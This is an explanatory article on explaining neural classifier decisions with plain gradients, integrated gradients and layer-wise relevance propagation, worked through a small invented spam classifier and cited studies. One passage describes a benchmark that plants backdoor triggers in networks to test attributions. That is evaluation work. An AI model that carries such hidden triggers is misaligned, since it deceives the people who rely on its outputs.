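# Plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as ways to explain a neural classifier's decision

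## What a relevance score is, and which output it explains

A neural classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, for example an email to spam or legitimate mail, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose the layout of the units but do not write the decision rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numerical settings until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The classifier may be very accurate, but a person cannot tell from the settings why it classified a particular email as spam.

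Attribution methods are meant to fill that gap by assigning every feature of one input a number, its relevance to one output of the classifier. A feature may be a pixel, a word, a permission that an app requests or a yes/no property of an email. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, define the explanation of a decision on the input x = (x1, …, xd) as a vector r = (r1, …, rd) of each feature's relevance to that prediction. Positive relevance counts towards the class in question, and negative relevance counts against it.

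Plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are three long-established ways to compute such a vector, and they often produce different numbers for the same decision. Each relevance score applies to a single decision, so the same feature can have a large score in one email and a score of zero in the next. The scores describe the classifier, which may have learned something false about emails.

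### How a classifier arrives at a score

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In a very common design it then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero:

a = max(0, w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b)

Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The ReLU makes the network hard to explain because the effect of a feature depends on which neurons the other features have pushed below zero. Without the ReLU or some other nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the weights of that sum would be the explanation.

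The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

A classifier with only two classes needs just one output score and a threshold. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret such a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class.

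A gradient lists the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone rises by a very small amount. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass from the output to the input. Along each route, it multiplies by the weight of every connection, and by zero wherever a ReLU has set a negative sum to zero. Where several routes lead to the same feature, it adds their products. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with each weight, so standard software libraries already contain it.

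### A spam classifier with six features

A small invented classifier makes these quantities concrete. Six yes/no features describe an email, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two of them, x1 and x2, record whether each of two trigger words occurs. The others record a shortened link (x3), an attachment (x4), a sender whom the recipient knows (x5) and a digital signature (x6). The score is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(2·x3 + x4 − 2) − ReLU(x5 + 3·x6)

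and a positive score means spam. In the terms above, this is a network with one hidden layer of three neurons and an output neuron with a bias of 1.

An email with both trigger words, a shortened link, an attachment, a known sender and no signature has the features (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

| Hidden neuron | Sum before the ReLU | Value for this email | Value for the all-zero input | Weight in the score |
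|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Link and attachment: ReLU(2·x3 + x4 − 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sender: ReLU(x5 + 3·x6) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The score is therefore 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the classifier labels the email as spam. For an input with none of the six properties, the score is 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, which is on the border.

The neuron for the words works in reverse. It has the value 1 when neither word occurs, and then takes one point off the score. One trigger word is enough to bring it to 0, and the other changes nothing further. Deleting one of the two words from the email therefore leaves the score at 1, while deleting both lowers it to 0. Any method that gives the two words separate numbers needs a rule for how much credit each one gets.

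The link and the attachment behave in the opposite way. Neither alone raises the sum in their neuron above zero, so they add a point only when both are present. The known sender subtracts one point. A signature would have subtracted three more, but there is none.

### White-box and black-box methods

The three methods are white-box methods, which use the network's weights and internal values, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Warnecke and colleagues describe two well-known black-box methods, LIME and SHAP, which set features to zero at random, record how the prediction changes and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. An auditor who can reach a classifier only through a remote service has to use a black-box method. The explanation is then based on an approximation of the classifier and omits any information the weights could have added. Operators of a malware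 scanner or a spam filter can usually use white-box methods, since predictions and explanations often run in the same system.

Among white-box methods, integrated gradients needs only the gradient, so it works on most neural networks. LRP needs a network with a recognisable sequence of layers, and a rule for each type of layer. It takes more work to set up but runs faster. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, Samek and colleagues measured 204.1 explanations per second for LRP, 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, a black-box method that covers up one part of the image at a time.

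### Three different questions

With plain gradients, the relevance of a feature is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in it. The relevances have no fixed total. For yes/no features, such as whether an email contains a trigger word, the small change is hypothetical because the feature can only be 0 or 1.

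Integrated gradients explain the change in output between a baseline and the actual input. The user picks the baseline, a reference input that stands for "no signal". The method divides the change among the features by accumulating gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. In the spam example, with the all-zero input as the baseline, the change is 1 − 0 = 1.

LRP divides the output score itself. It passes the score back through the layers, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, until it reaches the features. In the spam example, the score equals the change that integrated gradients divides, 1, only because the score at the baseline is 0. If the constant in the formula were 2 instead of 1, LRP would divide a score of 2, while integrated gradients would still divide a change of 1.

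The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many reported disagreements between methods to differences of this sort. Two methods that compute different quantities need not agree, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong.

### Logit, probability or difference

Each of the three questions refers to "the output", but a classifier has more than one. A user can explain the logit of a class, its probability, or the difference between the logits of two classes. The user makes this choice before applying any of the methods, and it can reverse the sign of a relevance score.

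The logit is a common choice, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a basic objection to it in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The new network therefore makes the same decisions and has the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

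The spam classifier shows how severe this problem can be. If f is the logit for spam and legitimate mail always has a logit of 0, the probability of spam is e / (e + 1), or 0.731. Adding g(x) = 5·x5 to both logits raises each by 5 whenever the recipient knows the sender.

| Quantity for the example email | Original network | With 5·x5 added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for spam | 1 | 6 |
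| Logit for legitimate mail | 0 | 5 |
| Probability of spam | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Derivative of the spam logit with respect to x5 | −1 | +4 |
| Derivative of the logit difference with respect to x5 | −1 | −1 |

An explanation of the altered network's spam logit would count a known sender as evidence for spam, even though the network makes the same decision as the original on every possible email. Changing the attribution method does not help. Integrated gradients would add the full 5 points to the relevance of x5, and LRP would start from a score of 6 instead of 1.

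The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because g cancels: (z_a + g) − (z_b + g) = z_a − z_b. More generally, the difference equals log(p_a / p_b), the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so any change to the logits that keeps the probabilities the same also keeps the difference the same. The score f is already such a difference, because it is the spam logit minus the other class's logit, which is 0. The objection therefore does not apply to a two-class classifier with a single score.

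How much damage the shift does in ordinary networks is harder to say. The argument proves that training leaves g free, but not that training tends to produce a misleading g. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the logit gradients of standard image classifiers look orderly and pick out sensible regions. They hypothesize that each logit also roughly measures how typical an input is of the logit's class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by adding a training term that pulls this implicit measure towards the real distribution of the images. The gradients became better explanations when the match improved and worse when it deteriorated, though accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20% with the added term. If the hypothesis is right, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows what makes a picture typical of dogs, which need not be what separates dogs from wolves.

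Probabilities are also immune to the shift, and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that they are generally the better choice. The derivative of a probability works out as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_i · ∂z_i/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes. The expression in brackets compares the chosen class with the average of all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises every logit at the same rate gets zero, as it should, since it has no influence on the decision. Lerma and Lucas add an argument from training. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so the derivative of that one probability captures the whole effect of a feature on the loss. The logit of the correct class does not, because the loss depends on the other logits too.

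The drawback is saturation, where relevances shrink toward zero as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, the formula reduces to p·(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit difference. For the example email, p·(1 − p) is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197, so the known sender's relevance changes from −1 to −0.197. With a score of 10, the factor would be about 0.00005, and every relevance would be close to zero. The features within one email keep their order because they all shrink by the same factor, but relevances can't be compared between emails because the factor varies with p.

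Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and probabilities for integrated gradients, whose path usually crosses a region where the probability still changes. Experiments support only part of this advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attributions on networks with backdoors, hidden triggers that force a certain output. Methods in the integrated-gradients family did better with logits, and the results of gradient methods fluctuated between the two outputs. The benchmark measures how well an attribution locates the trigger, while the argument for probabilities concerns what training optimises, so both may well be correct.

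Gradients tied to the probabilities are not guaranteed to be stable either. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of the loss can differ significantly between networks even when the loss values do not.

### Why one class instead of another

To explain a difference of logits, the user has to choose two classes: the target, which is the class to explain, and the foil, which is the class to compare it with. Researchers call this contrastive attribution. It is most useful when there are many classes. A language model, for example, has tens of thousands, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

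Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An explanation of "barking" alone usually gives the most relevance to "from". That word does call for a verb in -ing, but "crying" and "walking" would fit the grammar just as well. A contrastive explanation shows why the model prefers "barking" to a chosen alternative, called the foil, so features that support both equally drop out. The explanation therefore changes with the foil. The word "dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", and "stop" makes it more likely than "walking".

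For plain gradients and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the value of the feature), Yin and Neubig subtract the foil's output from the target's and take the gradient of the result. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) expresses the same idea as the target's attribution minus the foil's, and extends it to integrated gradients. Subtracting before or after computing relevance gives the same result for signed gradients and integrated gradients, because the relevance of a difference is the difference of the relevances. The order does matter when absolute values are used.

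Yin and Neubig tested whether the contrast helps with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". They used simple rules to mark the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers". On the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally matched the marked words better than the ordinary versions, which did not always do better than random scores. The test assumes that the models rely on the same word a grammarian would. That is plausible for number agreement, but the test cannot establish it.

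More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to actual mistakes in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected 926 failures of small open language models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (long tasks for agents), MATH and EvalPlus (programming). In each failure they looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative that would have led back toward a correct answer. They then subtracted the right token's logit from the wrong token's and used a version of LRP for language models to distribute the difference among the input tokens. Input tokens with positive relevance support the wrong token over the right one, and those with negative relevance do the opposite.

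They kept only pairs with a difference above 1. A difference of 1 means that the wrong token is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the right one, the same odds that the spam classifier gives its example email. They also required that the alternative token repair the answer. These two conditions left 17.0% of the failures on GAIA2, 19.6% on EvalPlus, 20.8% on IFEval and 40.7% on MATH. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on a single token, which excludes many mistakes.

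One prompt asked for a travel itinerary and forbade commas. The smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have kept to the rule, and the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance. In a larger model of the same family, the word's relevance was clearly negative. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little relevance on words that should have mattered. On three of them, the relevances of the input tokens were enough to reveal a pattern in most cases. On MATH, a substantial share of the errors stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the inner layers. In one of these errors, the model chose the digit 0 over 1 while calculating a power of 1.0175, an arithmetic slip that no word in the prompt explains. Sorting the errors into patterns relied on human judgement, and two of the researchers checked the findings independently.

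The same choice of output now appears outside language models. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the margin between a target class and a foil among automatically extracted concepts instead of input features. A concept can raise the margin by supporting the target, suppressing the foil, or both, and explaining only the target's logit would miss the concept's effect on the foil.

Studies do not all explain the same output, however. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for studies that report attributions starts with the output. They say a study should state whether it explains a logit, a probability, a loss or something else, and that anyone comparing two methods should first check that both explain the same quantity. Their sample entry for an image classifier names the logit of the predicted class, without a foil class for comparison, and a shift of all the logits can distort that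 quantity.

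## Computing and reading plain gradients

Once the user has chosen an output, computing the plain gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass stores the sum in each neuron, and the backward pass uses these sums to determine which ReLUs block a route to the features. The number of passes is the same for six features as for a million pixels.

In the spam example, the neuron for the words has a sum of −1, so its derivative is 0 and both trigger words get 0. The neuron for the link and the attachment has a weight of +1 in the score, so the link gets 1 × 2 = 2 and the attachment gets 1 × 1 = 1. The sender neuron has a weight of −1, which gives the known sender −1 × 1 = −1 and the signature −1 × 3 = −3. The plain gradient is (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3).

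The gradient with the largest absolute value is for the digital signature, which the email does not have. The gradients for the two trigger words in the email are zero. Both results are correct for small changes to the features, but they are odd explanations of why the filter marked this email as spam.

### Origins

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the class probability. One of their tests used 150 iris flowers and a classifier that separated the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. This classifier had no gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and used the approximation's gradients. Petal size mattered most for both other species, but in opposite directions. *Iris setosa* differed from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its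 larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to a large image network with 1,000 classes, using the class score instead of the probability. The paper starts from a linear classifier, S = w·I + b, where the size of each weight in w indicates how much the matching pixel of the image I matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image this formula approximates it, with w equal to the gradient of the score at that image. For the logit of a ReLU network, the formula is exact until some neuron switches on or off.

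They also used the gradients to locate objects. They took the pixels with the largest gradients, extended them to neighbouring areas of similar colour and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from class labels, not object positions, so its gradients contain some information about where an object is. The test does not establish that the network based its decision on those pixels.

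### From derivatives to one number per feature

Simonyan and colleagues kept only the absolute values of the gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether this helps depends on the data. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background have gradients of opposite sign, although both are evidence for a ball. In a set of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

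For yes/no features the sign has a fixed meaning, which is lost when we take absolute values. The absolute values for the example email are (0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 3), so the known sender looks as important as the attachment, although the sender counts against spam and the attachment counts for it. But the sign can be wrong even when we keep it. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) removed random sets of features and compared the change in the output with the sum of the removed features' relevances. On Inception V3, a large image network, every gradient-based method they tested was poor at predicting the sign. They tested gradient × input but not the plain gradient.

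A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, while a heatmap needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, added up the channels. They also attributed a third option to Simonyan and colleagues, the square root of the sum of squares, although the original text says the maximum. For a pixel with derivatives of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, the results are:

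- 0.6 for the maximum, which is the rate of change for the most sensitive channel;
- 0.2 for the sum, which is the rate when all three channels brighten together;
- 0.79 for the square root of the sum of squares, which is the rate for the most effective change of colour.

Text raises the same problem on a larger scale. A language network represents each token by an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each number. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries gives each token one positive number but loses the sign. Multiplying each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adding the products keeps the sign, and the result equals the derivative with respect to a yes/no switch for that token. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same effect for DNA, where four yes/no inputs encode the letter at each position, and gradient × input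 leaves only the gradient for the letter that is present.

A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that this can make a heatmap almost entirely black unless the user caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile. After capping, the colours no longer show how much larger the top pixels' gradients are.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Multiplying the gradient by the value of the feature changes what the number means. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of the capital C that two investments will produce in ten years:

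C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The plain gradient is (1.05, 10). An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so new money should go into the second. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The capital is then $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second (the paper misprints the last amount as $1,000). These two contributions are the values of gradient × input, which ranks the investments in the opposite order from the plain gradient.

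The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and gradient × input estimates contribution. Sensitivity also depends on the feature's units. If x2 were measured in thousands of dollars, its derivative would be 10,000 instead of 10, but its contribution would still be $10,000. Ranking features by their plain gradients therefore makes little sense when the features are on different scales, such as the size of an attachment in bytes and the number of links in an email.

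The table gives both quantities for the example email. The last column shows the actual change in the score when one property flips between yes and no and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Value | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Change in score after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger word (x1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second trigger word (x2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortened link (x3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
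| Attachment (x4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Known sender (x5) | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Signature (x6) | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Gradient × input removes the absent signature from the list. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input goes to zero. The estimate is exact for the attachment and the known sender, but for the link it is twice the actual change, because the neuron's sum reaches zero when x3 has fallen to 0.5 and lowering x3 further has no effect.

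The values of gradient × input add up to 2, although the score is 1. With the neurons on or off as they are for this email, the classifier reduces to

f = 2·x3 + x4 − x5 − 3·x6 − 1

The constant −1 is the output neuron's bias of 1 plus the bias of −2 in the neuron for the link and the attachment. It belongs to no feature, so gradient × input leaves it out, and the total differs from the score by 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that one LRP propagation rule gives the same values as gradient × input in ReLU networks.

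Multiplying the gradient by the input also means that a feature with the value zero gets no relevance. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero stands for black, the pixels of a black ball can't receive any relevance, even if the classifier recognises the ball. If the developer has standardised the features by subtracting their averages, zero stands for the average, so the same happens to any feature with an average value. Smilkov and colleagues also note that the products look sharper than plain gradients partly because the picture itself is sharp.

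Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much sensitivity and contribution can differ. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaotic motion, so their results concern predicted quantities rather than classes. Over 500 states of the system, the correlation between plain gradients and the scores from gradient × input and LRP was between −0.08 and 0.02. When they compared absolute values, the correlation was at most 0.35. Plain gradients peaked near the centre of the system, where a small change in x or y can send the motion into a different loop. Gradient × input gave x and y little relevance there because their values are close to zero.

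Photographs show a similar contrast. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, found large gradients on the empty street in a picture of a scooter. They suggest that a motorbike-like shape there would raise the score. This may be true, but the gradient measures only the effect of a small change, and adding such a shape is a large one.

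### Saturation inside the network

Explaining a logit avoids the saturation that comes from the softmax, but the same problem can arise inside the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet x is the only feature, so it accounts for the whole difference between f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1.

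The spam classifier computes the same function of its trigger words, with x = x1 + x2, which is 2 when an email contains both. An email with only one of the words is a worse case. The sum in the neuron is then exactly 0, where the ReLU has a corner and no derivative. Simonyan and colleagues follow the usual convention and set the derivative there to 0, so the word gets no relevance, although deleting it would lower the score by 1.

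Baehrens and colleagues already recognised this problem. Their gradient is zero at the centre of a cluster of examples, where the probability of the class is highest. They suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify the feature that matters but not the direction of its effect. They acknowledged that this does not help where the function is completely flat. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero wherever they exist.

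Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Sequences with only one of them belonged to the other class. In the sequence they plot, gradient × input misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference input, finds both patterns. Saturation would explain the result, but one sequence does not show how common the problem is.

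### Noise in deep networks

Plain gradients for photographs tend to be noisy, with high values on seemingly random pixels. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found a possible cause while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They compared the gradients of untrained networks at different inputs, starting with networks that had a single number as input and output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. The gradient changed gradually with the input when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, and knowing the gradient at one input didn't help predict the gradient at the next.

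Their proof counts the routes through the network. A gradient is a sum over the routes on which every neuron is on. The proof assumes that each input switches on half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs in any pair, so only half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. The share of common routes therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. After ten layers it is about 0.001.

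The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values of the neurons, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For L = 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales down what each layer adds.

These results apply to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease during training, but it does not disappear entirely. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too weak for a person to see. A trained network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for the three colours of one pixel changed sharply as the noise increased.

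Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that such fluctuations are meaningless local detail, but they acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the decision. In that case the noisy map is faithful, and a smoother map would be easier to read but less accurate.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise ε to each and averages the gradients:

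SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε_i)

The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Averaging the gradients cancels out fluctuations that differ from copy to copy and keeps what the copies have in common. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging the gradients in a small window around the input, to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data.

For photographs, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected the maps for 200 random images by eye and found them consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. This is good evidence that the maps are easier to read, but it does not establish that they are more accurate. A map can look convincing and still depend little on what the network has learned,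 so researchers also test attribution methods on networks with randomised weights.

With 50 copies, SmoothGrad needs 50 backward passes instead of one, and the user has to choose σ and n. The result is also no longer the gradient at the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient. The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that these out-of-range copies add their own noise to the map, and puts the share of that noise at up to 12.62%.

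Averaging does little to correct saturation. In the spam example with σ = 0.2, the neuron for the words is active in about one copy in 5,000, so the expected relevance of each trigger word is 0.0002. A σ of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.08. Either way, the copies contain values such as 0.9 or 1.2 for properties that can only be 0 or 1, and the classifier never receives such values in use.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that add noise, like SmoothGrad, from methods that change the backward pass. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values during the backward pass, so its results are no longer derivatives of the classifier's output. It produced the sharpest maps in the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the weakest at separating two objects in the same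 picture.

### Uses of the plain gradient

The plain gradient measures exactly how the output responds to a small change in the input, which is often what matters. An operator who wants to know how a spammer might get past the filter should look at the signature first, because adding one would lower the score from 1 to −2. A list of contributions would not include it. Ancona and colleagues make the same point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly to change the classifier's decision.

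Plain gradients also require fewer choices. Higgs and colleagues note that only plain gradients, of the scores they compare, need no baseline, since even gradient × input implicitly compares the input with zero. The user doesn't have to choose a propagation rule either.

Finally, the gradient depends only on the function that the network computes, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. A developer could replace the words part of the spam score, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) without changing the score of any possible email. For the example email, the old neuron was off and both new ones are on, so the gradient for each trigger word is now 1 − 1 = 0, the same as before. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

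An exact gradient can still be misleading about the world, because it describes only the network. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Higgs and colleagues could calculate the true sensitivities from the equations. The network's forecasts were almost perfect overall, but its gradients could be furthest from the true values in the regions where it forecast best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well with the wrong sensitivities. Higgs and colleagues also report that Tian and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, with a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

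## Computing integrated gradients

The plain gradient describes a classifier at a single point, so it gives the two trigger words in the example email zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, use the gradient at every point on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The relevance of feature i is

r_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

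where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that the feature covers between the baseline and the input.

With the all-zero baseline, the points on the line to the example email are (α, α, α, α, α, 0), and the neurons switch on or off on the way:

- The sum in the neuron for the words is 1 − 2α, which is positive until α = 1/2. Each trigger word has a derivative of 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its relevance is 1/2.
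- The sum for the link and the attachment is 3α − 2, which is positive only after α = 2/3. On the last third of the line, the link has a derivative of 2 and the attachment has a derivative of 1, so their relevances are 2/3 and 1/3.
- The sum for the sender is α, which is positive all the way. The known sender gets −1. The signature has a derivative of −3, but its value is 0 at both ends, so it gets 0.

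The resulting relevances are (1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 1/3, −1, 0). They add up to 1, the difference between the email's score and the baseline's, whereas those from gradient × input added up to 2.

### Why the relevances add up

This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α·(x − x′)) be the score at point α on the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is

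g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′))

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the relevances, so the relevances sum to f(x) − f(x′).

A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, but this doesn't affect the integral if the line crosses corners only at isolated points, such as α = 1/2 and α = 2/3 in the example. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a case where the whole line lies on a corner, max(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients are undefined there, but software still returns numbers. If the software sets the derivative at the corner to 0, x2 gets all the relevance when the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and x1 gets all of it when the network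 uses ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

Completeness lets users read relevances as shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms had identical relevances although they were bonded to different atoms, because a design flaw kept the network from fully combining the features of atoms and pairs.

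### How many steps the sum needs

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

r_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point takes as much computation as one plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because its output changes much less evenly along the line. They advise developers to compare the total relevance with f(x) − f(x′) and to use more steps if the two differ too much.

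The check can pass when the individual relevances are wrong. The table gives the results for the example email with different numbers of steps.

| Steps | Each trigger word | Link | Attachment | Known sender | Signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.497 | 0.667 | 0.333 | −1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

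With 4 steps, the trigger words get only half of their correct relevance, and the link gets one and a half times its correct relevance. The total is still exactly right because the words together are 0.5 too low and the link and the attachment together are 0.5 too high. With 20 steps, the total is slightly off, but no relevance is wrong by more than 0.05. A large gap in the total proves that the sum has too few steps, but individual values can be wrong even when there is no gap. To test them, a user can double the number of steps and see whether they change.

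### The axioms behind the method

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to test attribution methods by experiment but found no test that could separate a method's faults from those of the network or of unnatural test inputs. They therefore began with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | In the spam classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature has a nonzero relevance | For an email whose only property is one trigger word, the word gets 1 |
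| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input give the same relevances | Building the words part from two other neurons changes no relevance |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets 0 | A seventh feature that does not occur in the formula gets 0 |
| Linearity | The relevances for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their relevances | Doubling the score doubles every relevance |
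| Symmetry | Two features get equal relevance if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline | The trigger words get 1/2 each |

Plain gradients violate sensitivity because of saturation, and LRP violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy all five axioms. Sensitivity follows from completeness. If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the other features get zero attribution, so that feature gets the whole difference in the model's output.

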